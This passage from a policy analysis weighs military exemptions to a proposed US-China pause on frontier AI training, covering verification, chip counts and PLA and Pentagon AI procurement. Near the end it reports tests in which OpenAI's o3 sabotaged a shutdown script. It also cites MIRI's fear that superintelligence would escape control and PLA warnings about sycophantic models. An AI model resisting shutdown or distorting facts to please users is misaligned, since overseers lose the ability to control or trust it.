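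Public statements give Beijing some reason to choose a high p. When the first proposals for a six-month pause appeared in 2023, John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, answered "No", according to *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (Demarest, 2023). In September 2026 the Pentagon again said it would not slow AI development, including military AI, because adversaries would use the opportunity to gain ground, as *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (Népszava, 2026) reported. Both statements concern a slowdown without an agreement that binds China. An official who rejects a voluntary pause might still obey a treaty, so the statements are better evidence that Washington would seek an exemption than that it would cheat.

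### Comparing a leaky pause with the race

Advocates of a pause can reply that the calculation should compare a leaky pause with the current race, in which American companies and agencies train at full speed. An American programme running at two-fifths of that speed would be slower than the one China faces now.

The reply is correct about American progress, but the pause also stops China's own training. If China's pace in the race is a fraction r of the American pace, t months of racing widen the gap by (1 − r) × t months. A leaky pause leaves China less far behind than the race would only if p × s is smaller than 1 − r. With p = 0.5 and s = 0.4, this requires China to be moving at less than 80 per cent of the American speed. At 70 per cent, two years of racing would add 7.2 months to the gap, compared with 4.8 for the pause. If the two countries were moving equally fast, the race would add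 nothing and the pause would still add 4.8 months.

Chinese commentators generally believe that their country is advancing at least as fast as the United States. Qi cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found a 2.7 per cent performance gap between the best American and Chinese models, and says that leading models from the two countries have traded places in the rankings since early 2025. If the commentators are right, r is at least 1, and even a small chance of American evasion makes the pause a bad deal for China. The American lead in chips could change this. If export controls eventually slow Chinese training well below the American rate, a pause with some evasion would start to look better to Beijing, and so would an agreement reached before that happened.

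The size of the gap may also matter less than how advanced the best American models are. After two years of racing, those models would be 24 months of progress beyond today's. After a two-year pause in which an American programme continued at two-fifths speed, they would be 9.6 months beyond today's. Under the pause, China would be further behind but would face a less advanced American system. The relative gap probably matters more in a contest between hackers, where Chinese defenders rely on Chinese models. For the danger that Qing Yuan describes, the absolute level of the most advanced model matters more, and even a pause with substantial evasion would be better than the race.

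The calculation changes again if both countries can use the exemption. Suppose the PLA keeps training at 30% of American race speed while American agencies train at 40%. The gap then grows by only (0.4 − 0.3) × 24 = 2.4 months in two years. If the PLA managed 50%, the gap would shrink by 2.4 months. China might struggle to reach that speed with about a ninth of the American computing power. On the other hand, the Chinese state can direct its companies more firmly than Washington can, and might move their best researchers into exempt work faster. How the exemption treats contractors would therefore matter as much to Beijing as to Washington.

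Exempting both countries' militaries would suit a Chinese planner who cares mainly about keeping up with the United States. Both countries would then build their most advanced models in secret military programmes, out of reach of the outside evaluators Amodei wants in the companies and the third-party audits CCTV demanded.

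## The American case for an exemption, and the case for a halt without one

American officials have the same worry about China and express it more directly. On 8 September 2026, four days before Amodei called for pacing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Chinese "won't pause". He also warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

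Bessent was making a prediction, and Beijing has neither accepted nor rejected a pause that binds everyone. His remark is an argument against any pause, so it does not by itself support a military exemption. President Trump took the same line a few days later, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. An administration that thinks this way would need an exemption only if it were pushed into a pause anyway, for example by a serious accident or an act of Congress. It would then want to keep the Pentagon out of the pause for the same reasons it had opposed one.

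### Deterrence, cyber defence and cheating

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) set out those reasons in full in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in July by the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank that specialises in nuclear deterrence. They oppose every kind of arms control for AI. They do not ask for a military exemption, but most of their arguments apply more strongly to armed forces than to companies.

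They think the United States can plausibly keep "technical overmatch and escalation dominance" only by going as fast as possible. Overmatch means having clearly better weapons than an opponent. Escalation dominance means being able to win at whatever level of violence a conflict reaches, so that the opponent has no reason to raise the level. The Pentagon's own strategy rests on similar reasoning. Its first AI strategy, written in 2018, warned that China and Russia were investing heavily in military AI and that American forces without it would be left with obsolete equipment. In his January 2026 memorandum calling for an "AI-first" force, Hegseth told the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its makers intend. He also wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release.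 A halt that bound the companies would end that supply, so preserving this strategy would require an exemption that covered the Pentagon's contractors as well as the state's own computers.

The argument from cyber defence has more evidence behind it. Dodge and Hochberg cite two disclosures by Anthropic. In November 2025 the company reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding tool to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, and had broken into about four of them. In April 2026 it reported that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown security flaws, including at least one in every major operating system and browser, the oldest dating back 27 years. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude largely wrote the section describing these cases, but Anthropic had published both. If attackers can find flaws this quickly,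 defenders need a model at least as good to find and repair them first.

But finding and repairing flaws requires running a model, which a pause on training would allow. American defenders could keep using their best existing models on as many chips as they liked, and would fall behind only if China broke the agreement and trained something better. The deterrence argument also depends on China cheating, because a pause that both sides kept would preserve the American lead.

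Dodge and Hochberg are sure that China would cheat, and say that Beijing wants AI arms control partly because it "intends to" do so. They argue that cheating would be easier in China than in the United States. American courts enforce treaties against American companies and agencies, so the United States would mostly comply, while the Chinese Communist Party stands above the courts and could prevent enforcement. They add that a state which obeys an arms control treaty learns less about the banned weapon than a state which secretly builds it. This may be the best argument for exempting at least some military research, because a government that had trained no new models for two years might not recognise what a hidden Chinese model could do.

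Their claim that verification is nearly impossible is more doubtful. They point out that one model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with no change that an inspector could see. That is a strong objection to rules about how people use AI, but a limit on training would apply to chips and electricity. Dodge and Hochberg want Washington to control China's access to chips, including "the chips already in the wild", though they admit that the present controls leak badly. If chips are countable enough to deny to an enemy, they should be at least partly countable under an agreement, although export controls work mainly at the factory and the border, while a treaty would need access to Chinese sites.

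### Why military-civil fusion matters to Americans

Many Americans also doubt that a civilian-only halt is possible in China, mainly because of military-civil fusion (*junmin ronghe*), the Chinese policy of sharing technology, laboratories and staff between civil and military bodies. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and became chair of a new commission to run it in 2017. The government's AI plan, also from 2017, applied the policy to AI. A law passed that year requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work.

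Americans argue that the PLA can ask a private laboratory for its models, engineers or computers, and that the laboratory has no independent court where it could challenge the request. They conclude that any frontier model in China is potentially a military one. If an agreement stopped companies but exempted armies, a Chinese laboratory could accept a PLA contract and continue its work with the same people in the same building.

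Kania and Laskai (2021), in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, argued that American officials often treated military-civil fusion as accomplished when it was still struggling with bureaucratic barriers and a closed procurement system. They also noted that Chinese planners had borrowed much of the idea from the way the Pentagon works with American industry. A Chinese reader could point to Claude Gov as an example of that cooperation. But American companies have more freedom to refuse. It is hard to imagine a Chinese laboratory quarrelling with the PLA in public, whereas Anthropic has openly clashed with Washington over its role in military work, as The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026) notes, and Bessent still praised its model in April.

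Belief in military-civil fusion makes a military exemption less attractive to Washington. China would not sign an agreement that exempted only the Pentagon, so any exemption would have to cover the PLA too. If fusion works as its American critics describe, exempting the PLA would exempt the whole Chinese AI industry, while most American companies without defence contracts would have to stop. Someone who fully accepts the theory should therefore want either no pause, which is Dodge and Hochberg's conclusion, or a halt with no exemptions.

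### How the two suspicions differ

Each government expects the other to sign a pause agreement, stop its companies for show and let its armed forces continue. Each also suspects the motives of people who call for a slowdown. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) observed that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation of close to $1 trillion, just days before it proposed a pause in June. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said in September that Amodei's proposal smacked of "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to keep out newer rivals.

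Each side also thinks the other would benefit from a pause that everyone obeyed. Dodge and Hochberg say that slowing down helps China, which is behind, while Chinese commentators say it helps America, which is ahead. They are describing different pauses, since a ceiling would let the trailing country catch up to the limit, while a complete stop would preserve the gap.

Cheating would also affect the two countries differently, because a secret American programme would extend an existing lead, while a secret Chinese one would have to close the gap before it could overtake. Suppose the United States has halted, and China secretly continues at two-fifths of the American race speed. Using Finke's figure of a seven-month American lead, China would draw level after 7 ÷ 0.4 = 17.5 months. In April Bessent put the lead at three to six months, and with a three-month lead China would draw level after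 7.5 months. Both times fall within a two-year pause. Losing first place would probably be harder for an American president to defend at home than falling further behind would be for a Chinese leader, which may be why Washington's statements on the subject are so blunt.

The difference in chips works the other way. Chhabra (2025), who handles national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee in December that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. If each country hid 5 per cent of its chips, the hidden American stock would equal 45 per cent of China's total stock on Parrack's nine-to-one estimate (0.05 × 9). The same small error in counting would matter nine times as much to Beijing, so Beijing has good reason to fear a secret American programme even if it trusts the inspectors to find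 most of the chips.

Americans often add that their own government could not keep such a secret, because it faces a free press, Congress and whistleblowers. Dodge and Hochberg go further, writing that US institutions "precluded any form of cheating" during the Cold War. But in October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications without court warrants, and the public did not learn of it until December 2005, when *The New York Times* published the story after holding it for about a year. American institutions did expose the programme, which would be much less likely in China, but they took four years, by which time a two-year pause would have ended. A written exemption would weaken this safeguard, since a journalist who discovered the exempted training would have found nothing illegal.

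### Why MIRI would include armies

Scher and colleagues at MIRI think that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably escape its makers' control and so threaten everyone, wherever it was built. On this view, an army that trains a dangerous model also endangers its own country, whatever its intentions. Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) made the same point to a general audience in September in *Pause AI Development NOW*, writing that a superintelligence that escaped control would be "humanity's problem", not an American or a Chinese one. Three weeks later he was among the lawmakers who proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a new Cabinet department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

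Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China alone would gain perhaps a couple of years before a third country caught up. They therefore want every state to join the agreement, and they list secret state-backed projects by member states among the main ways it could fail. In 2025 they judged that large secret facilities probably did not exist yet but might appear as governments realised how valuable the technology was.

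Scher and colleagues expect that if governments merely volunteered their chips for monitoring, China "will assume the U.S. is hiding chips" and the United States would assume the same of China. They propose that states search for existing chips and put every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. An exempt military data centre would defeat this system even if its owners behaved perfectly, because inspectors could not tell whether missing chips had gone there or to a hidden project.

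The draft restricts research as well as training because better algorithms would let developers do more within its computation limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run at the draft's ceiling could match today's very large runs, which are a thousand times bigger, in a little over six years (3 to the power 6.3 is about 1,000). If exempt military laboratories kept improving algorithms and the methods leaked, the limits on everyone else would gradually weaken. This would probably take longer than six years, since one secret programme is likely to advance more slowly than the whole open field has.

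### Whether an exemption would defeat the purpose

The damage an exemption does depends partly on what the halt is for. If governments want to slow job losses or the spread of hacking tools to criminals, secret military training of AI models would matter fairly little. If they fear losing control of AI, the only thing that matters is how soon anyone trains a model that is too dangerous.

Suppose, for illustration, that such a model is 12 months away at race speed. An exempt programme working at one-tenth of that speed would take 120 months to reach it, so the halt would delay the model by nine years. A programme that included contractors and ran at four-fifths of race speed would take 15 months, a delay of only three months. The halt could therefore keep most of its benefit under a narrow exemption but would lose nearly all of it under a wide one.

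A narrow exemption might widen. A halt would leave thousands of frontier researchers and a great many chips largely idle, and only the exempt programme could use them. Each government would also feel pressure to expand its own programme because it could not see the other's. Military programmes would admit fewer outsiders than companies do, so mistakes would be less likely to be discovered.

Dodge and Hochberg's own evidence weakens the case for keeping control through speed. They describe tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even after researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. They conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is "incredibly important", but then recommend going as fast as possible, which would make sense if each new generation of models were easier to control than the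 last. These contrived tests of a 2025 model do not show that a military system would turn on its operators. But escalation dominance requires weapons that obey their operators, and Hegseth takes this obedience for granted in his instruction to accept imperfect alignment.

Pause advocates are asking governments to believe that advanced AI could cause a disaster whoever builds it. A defence ministry that expects advanced models to remain tools has good reason to want an exemption and little reason to want a halt. If the ministry agrees with MIRI, though, an exemption would let its own laboratory cause the disaster that the halt is meant to prevent. A demand for an exemption would therefore be some evidence that a government had agreed to a pause without really believing in the danger.

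### Whether either government would sign without one

Neither government would sign such an agreement today. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead and risk exposing secrets during inspections, and Trump has told reporters that the United States leads China and should stay ahead. A formal treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. Beijing has not indicated whether it would open the PLA's computing centres to Americans, but Chinese experts think military limits would be hard to verify, which suggests that it would be reluctant.

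American policy has moved a little. Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with China on 16 September, eight days after predicting that it would not pause, according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Scoop*. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that in November Bessent expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither step limits training.

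A president who took the danger seriously but distrusted China might still want an exemption as insurance. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders could one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Their draft offers some insurance without an exemption, because it lets countries keep their existing chips and run existing models on them. If China cheated, the United States could restart quickly with nine times as much computing power as China. Scher and colleagues treat this short restart time as a weakness, and it does make the plan worse at preventing superintelligence, but it may also be the plan's most useful feature for persuading Washington to sign without an exemption. Beijing would have much less insurance unless the agreement also changed who could buy chips.

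### Exempting both armies openly

A compromise would be to exempt both armed forces openly and on equal terms, though neither government has publicly proposed this. Neither side would have to pretend that its military had stopped AI development, and legal programmes would create less suspicion than hidden ones. An open exemption might also serve deterrence better than secret training, since a weapon deters only if the opponent knows it exists. It would fit both governments' habit of leaving defence out of AI rules.

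An equal exemption is hard to define. Identical wording for both militaries would favour the United States, which has more chips. Military-civil fusion might offset some of that advantage by bringing Chinese companies under the exemption, but Americans would object to that. If each side could use the same share of its chips, say 5 per cent, the American programme would again be nine times larger.

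An equal limit on computation would be fairer to China. Each military might be allowed 10²⁶ FLOP of training a year, a tenth of one very large run. That would take about 3,200 H100s running all year at peak speed, or about 6,400 at a more realistic half speed. Washington would give up its advantage in chips only for exempt training, and it could still deploy existing models far more widely than China.

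Inspectors would have to count the computation at the exempt military sites, however, and much of an exemption's appeal to a defence ministry is that it keeps foreign inspectors out. Without inspectors, each side would have only the other's word that its programme was small, and a cautious government would assume it was not. If the two sides did agree to admit inspectors, they would already have solved the hardest practical problem of a halt with no exemption.

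## What the Chinese military wants from AI and how much depends on frontier training

Whether Beijing would want an exemption for the PLA depends on how much of the PLA's AI programme needs new frontier models. Most of what the PLA has openly tried to buy does not need them. Hacking is the clearest exception, and some command and planning work may be another.

### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese military writers describe three overlapping stages of modernization. Mechanization gave the PLA tanks, ships and aircraft. Informatization links them to networks, sensors and precision weapons. Intelligentization (*zhinenghua*) adds AI and related technologies. The PLA expects "intelligentized warfare" to follow, in which AI shapes how armies find targets, make decisions and strike. In 2017 Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up the third stage before it had finished the first two. The PLA has never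 published an official concept of intelligentized warfare, and Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, thinks the definition is vague on purpose.

China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" but that the PLA "still lags far behind the world's leading militaries". It listed "technology surprise" and a widening generation gap in technology among the risks to China's security. These passages were about weapons in general and were written years before anyone proposed a pause. But a pause that American agencies could evade would create both risks, because the gap would grow without China being able to see it.

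Later documents made intelligentization a current task. The five-year plan for 2021–25 directed the military to "accelerate integrated development" of all three stages. Xi's report to the 2022 party congress called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities, and in October 2025 the party's Central Committee repeated the three-stage formula in its outline for the next plan. Xi returned to AI in July 2026, calling for wider military use of it at a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, according to *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Sizov 2026).

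China's military press is enthusiastic about AI. In October, PLA Daily's *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026) opened with Friedrich Engels's remark that new technology almost forces armies to change how they fight, often against their commanders' will. In November, PLA Daily's *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026) argued that AI is changing how wars are won, and that understanding this change is key to gaining an advantage. That prospect appeals to a military that considers itself behind. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors.

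The newspaper has also been cautious about AI. For years it has told officers that AI will not replace commanders, though Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that this promise can be kept. Liu (2026) reported in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that in June the newspaper warned of a "severe threat" from models that distort facts to suit their users.

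Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, gave a fuller account in the journal *China Military Science* in August. According to Sizov, Zhu wants the PLA to collect huge amounts of combat data, display the battlefield in real time, use algorithms to draw up the best plans and automate some decisions. This programme depends heavily on data and networks. The white paper and the five-year plan set no target for the size of the PLA's models, so its purchases are a better guide to what it needs.

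### What the PLA has tried to buy

The largest public study of these purchases is *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA posted between January 2023 and December 2024. The analysts found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, which also translated them, and then read a large number themselves. They counted anything that might support AI, including data collection, drones and chips, so the PLA wanted far fewer than 9,000 AI models.

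The requests concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. Many were for decision support, software that gathers information and suggests what to do. Militaries everywhere are buying such software, but the PLA also wants it because its leaders distrust their own officers' judgement. One unit asked for a system that would use "large foundation models" to process video, images, speech, text and code together. Another wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles. Several asked for forecasts of political tension or unrest based on news and social media.

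Requests for sensing and targeting tools often addressed American strengths at sea and in space. PLA units wanted software that tracks ships by combining satellite, radar and video data, recognises submarines from their sound, or works out a satellite's orbit. Others wanted to detect and jam satellite signals.

For psychological operations, one unit requested a library of deepfake material (for making realistic fake video or audio) from sources in at least ten languages. For cyber operations, the PLA sought decoy systems to lure intruders and tools to test the strength of encryption methods, probably including one that Japan's government once used. There was also much routine security work. One request for a surveillance system listed more than 1,000 cameras and 250 drones.

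Most of the budgets were small, and many contracts allowed only three to six months for delivery. Nobody could build a frontier data centre and train a new model on such a budget and schedule. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA is trying out many prototypes and expects some to fail. They found no requests for major weapons systems. According to Hvylya's *China's defense AI experiments move faster than the Pentagon can procure*, the same three analysts later wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the PLA is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" and is betting on incremental gains.

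### Language models on military networks

The CSET sample ends just before January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a freely downloadable model that works through problems step by step. PLA units took it up quickly. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents requesting DeepSeek-based tools over six months of 2025. These were a tiny share of the notices on the platform, which posts around 25,000 a day. Most of the winning bidders were private companies.

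McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes some of the Chinese military's requests for AI. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber range (a practice network for hackers and defenders) that could use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack". That August, another unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, write documents, analyze flight paths and compare images. Other units sought DeepSeek for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles and for propaganda.

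Two committees of the US House of Representatives found that the PLA asked in January 2026 for servers that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models for a command system, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The committees also reported that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited the headquarters of Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, several times, most recently in August. They had only "moderate confidence" that the visits showed a channel between the unit and the company, and they did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

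The computing power in these requests is modest. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to use a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and a smaller Qwen model in electromagnetic and infrared research. Even at peak speed, 16 H100s would take about 2,000 years to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, so the laboratory was clearly planning to run or adapt existing models. The DeepSeek model was probably the one the company made by retraining Llama, a model from the American company Meta.

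PLA researchers also train small models to imitate the answers of larger ones, a method called distillation. The small models are cheaper to run and can operate on closed networks. In AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found military researchers using the method widely, sometimes with American models. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941 couldn't give classified material to an outside model, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries. Others shrank an image-processing model so that drones could analyse video after losing contact with their operators.

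Cheung estimates in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* that Chinese journals take one to two years to publish, so published papers show the minimum the PLA can do now. The choice of GPT-3.5 is still informative because the model was already old when the paper appeared in 2025, and the researchers found it good enough for the job.

PLA experts disagree about DeepSeek. Supporters at the National University of Defense Technology praise its low computing needs and its ability to run on Huawei chips, which suggests that they value efficiency and independence from foreign chips at least as much as the highest scores. Experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy object that R1 is too big for small unmanned vehicles and that V3, which they describe as more compact, sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and the full versions are the same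 size, so the academy's experts may have tested reduced versions. Other military researchers reported uneven response times and tests too small to support firm conclusions.

### The obstacles that Chinese experts describe

If weak models were the PLA's main problem, Chinese experts would presumably have said so. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and found 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers or researchers wrote 20 of the 59, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. The experts hoped AI would help China catch up with the United States, but many thought the PLA was still behind.

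They worried about how the PLA collects, manages and analyses military data, and about its shortage of high-end sensors. They found its technical standards and testing too weak. They also doubted that it could protect its networks, keep communications working in an intense war, or build AI that commanders could trust. Some feared that untrustworthy systems would hit friendly troops or civilians, or escalate a conflict.

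The lack of data is hard to fix because the PLA has not fought a major war since 1979. A halt to frontier training would not stop it from collecting data in exercises, improving sensors or testing software, and a two-year halt might give it time to do these things before the next generation of models arrived.

The study is less useful for judging today's language models. Nearly all the articles predate ChatGPT's release in late November 2022, so they could hardly have listed a lack of frontier language models as an obstacle. Chinese authors also take a professional risk if they criticise the PLA openly, so Bresnick treated recommendations for future work as signs of present weakness. This is reasonable, but it makes the list of obstacles partly an interpretation.

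The PLA's trust in AI may depend on model quality. A better model might stop assigning targets too aggressively, but it could still predict that an attack would succeed because a general wanted that answer. The PLA would need realistic tests to find out whether a model had either problem, and Chinese experts consider its testing weak.

### Which capabilities need new models

The PLA's requests range from small detection programs to systems that would benefit from the best model in the world. Probasco and colleagues did not count them by technique or task because many are too vague to classify, so the sorting below is this report's.

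| What the PLA wants | What it mainly requires | Probable effect of a two-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| Target recognition, sonar analysis, signal detection and jamming | Small models, good sensors and data | Very small |
| Drone swarms and base security | Small models, reliable communications | Very small |
| Translation, intelligence summaries, propaganda | Existing general models, adapted | Small |
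| Command and planning | Existing models now, perhaps more reliable reasoning later | Uncertain |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | The best model available | Large if American models keep improving |

Small special-purpose models take little computation to train. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, takes about 10¹⁸ FLOP, or a billionth of a very large frontier run. One H100 could do it in 17 minutes at peak speed. A military system would need more training on images of its own targets, but ResNet-50's training compute is 10,000 times below the level at which even MIRI's strict draft treaty would require approval. Small models can also run on board a drone, which has little power to spare, and keep working when an enemy jams the radio.

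Adapting an existing language model takes more computation but is still far from frontier training. Engineers estimate the computation for training as

**FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

If a PLA unit further trained a model of 70 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of military text, or roughly 7 billion words, it would use 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹⁰, or about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The 16 H100s that the PLA laboratory requested could do that in about three days at peak speed. A halt on frontier training would almost certainly allow this work, and the PLA could repeat it whenever it had new data.

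Hacking is different because recent gains have come from new general models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, cites an American developer's finding that by September Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete software attacks on its own about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Using an older model on more chips would probably not make up for such a gain, at least against well-defended networks. Even so, CNAS (2026), an American think tank, judged in June that existing Chinese models could already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations, and it argued for paying more attention to what they can do than to how far they trail American ones.

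The case that command and planning depend on frontier training is weaker. A model that reasons better should notice more of the flaws in a plan, and a more reliable one would need less checking. But no public procurement evidence compares older and newer models at PLA staff work. Units have also asked for DeepSeek in command systems while military researchers were still reporting unstable results in testing.

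### What procurement notices cannot show

Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that the notices exclude classified purchases and do not show whether a supplier delivered a working product or whether any unit used it. The original notices are no longer online, and CSET left out references to individual documents because they are sensitive, so other researchers cannot easily check its reading of them.

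The sample is also biased toward small, cheap systems, because the PLA posts public notices largely to attract companies that have not worked with it before, often for small experiments. If the PLA secretly paid DeepSeek or Zhipu to train a very large model, the contract would not appear in the sample. The lack of any request for frontier training is therefore only weak evidence that the PLA doesn't want it.

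Some better evidence comes from McFaul and Bresnick, who write that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories rather than the Chinese government are building the country's most capable models, and that the PLA is adopting those models. A separate military programme would have to compete with these laboratories for scarce chips and researchers. Such a programme could exist, but it would spend heavily on capabilities that the PLA can get by downloading models.

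Notices can also make the PLA's needs look greater than they are. Chinese companies and government offices adopted DeepSeek widely in 2025, after Xi had met its founder. A military unit might therefore have asked for it by name because it was fashionable and politically safe, whether or not the unit's work needed the newest model.

### How much a halt would cost the PLA

The public evidence suggests that a two-year halt binding both countries would do the PLA fairly little harm. Most of the requests involve small systems or existing language models, and the PLA has hardly finished testing the models it already has. It would lose some improvements in planning and the chance to overtake the United States through a Chinese breakthrough. The harm would grow if the halt lasted much longer, because the PLA would eventually have got most of what it could from existing models.

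Counting requests could still understate the loss, because falling behind in hacking alone could reduce the value of everything else on the list. The PLA's leading theory of how to win, "system destruction warfare", is to paralyse an enemy by attacking its communications, sensors and command systems, and an enemy could do the same to the PLA. The PLA's ship trackers and drone swarms would need no new frontier model, but they would be much less useful if American hackers had broken into the networks that connect them.

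The size of this loss depends on what American agencies do. If they also stopped training, Chinese defenders would face attackers with today's best models. In the earlier illustration, an American exemption that included contractors widened the gap by 19.2 months over a two-year halt. Zhipu's model needed only five months to match Mythos Preview in building attacks, but China could not catch up that way if its own laboratories had stopped training. American hackers' advantage, which today lasts a few months, might then last for years. Patching and careful network design would reduce the damage, since many attacks exploit flaws that defenders already know about, but Beijing could not count on these measures to protect its command systems.

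An American exemption could also deprive China of new models for distillation, in which one model is trained on the outputs of another. American officials accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. Beijing rejects the accusations, and Moonshot AI has denied that it built Kimi K3 by distillation, but Chinese military researchers have published papers describing the practice. Under a universal halt, they could keep distilling existing models. Under a civilian-only halt, the newest American models would probably be classified, and the PLA could no longer learn from them by paying for access or getting around a company's restrictions. Even its small models might improve more slowly.

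A matching exemption would be of little immediate use to the PLA unless it covered companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, which supply its best models. If the PLA were allowed to train only on its own computers, it would have to build a frontier laboratory or bring in the companies' engineers and chips. Beijing would therefore have the same military reason as the Pentagon to insist on an exemption for contractors.

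## What US defence and intelligence agencies could keep doing

American agencies rely on commercial AI laboratories at least as heavily as the PLA does. They buy access to frontier models, adapt them and run them on secure computers. There is no public evidence that any agency has trained a frontier model itself. If a pause stopped the companies from developing better models, the agencies could keep using the ones they already had, but they would need a new source for better ones.

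### What the Pentagon buys

The Pentagon's AI service for ordinary staff is GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. More than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors can use it, and it had almost 1.7 million users by July, according to Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026). The Pentagon expected to add Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, in early 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). In February, OpenAI promised a custom ChatGPT in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), but neither Grok nor ChatGPT arrived until 31 August.

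GenAI.mil handles sensitive but unclassified data, and its ChatGPT supports document-heavy work such as planning, logistics and administration (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Its users are some way behind the frontier. One official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems, where staff could not build AI agents (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

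The Pentagon also runs commercial frontier models on classified networks, including in the Maven Smart System, battlefield software from Palantir. An unnamed official said in *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) that the department had recently integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release, compared with Hegseth's target of 30 days.

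In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to use and adapt their models. Each contract is worth up to $200 million, while a frontier laboratory spends billions of dollars a year on computing.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI contracts must allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer gave offices at most 180 days to remove it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from a court opinion.

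The courts have split over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled against the government, finding that it had wanted to make a public example of the company. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law, but Lin's ruling remained in effect, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

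Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent that the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other suppliers by 10 September. Michael thought depending on one model had been a mistake because that model might have fallen behind the frontier. His remedy was to buy from several companies rather than train a government model.

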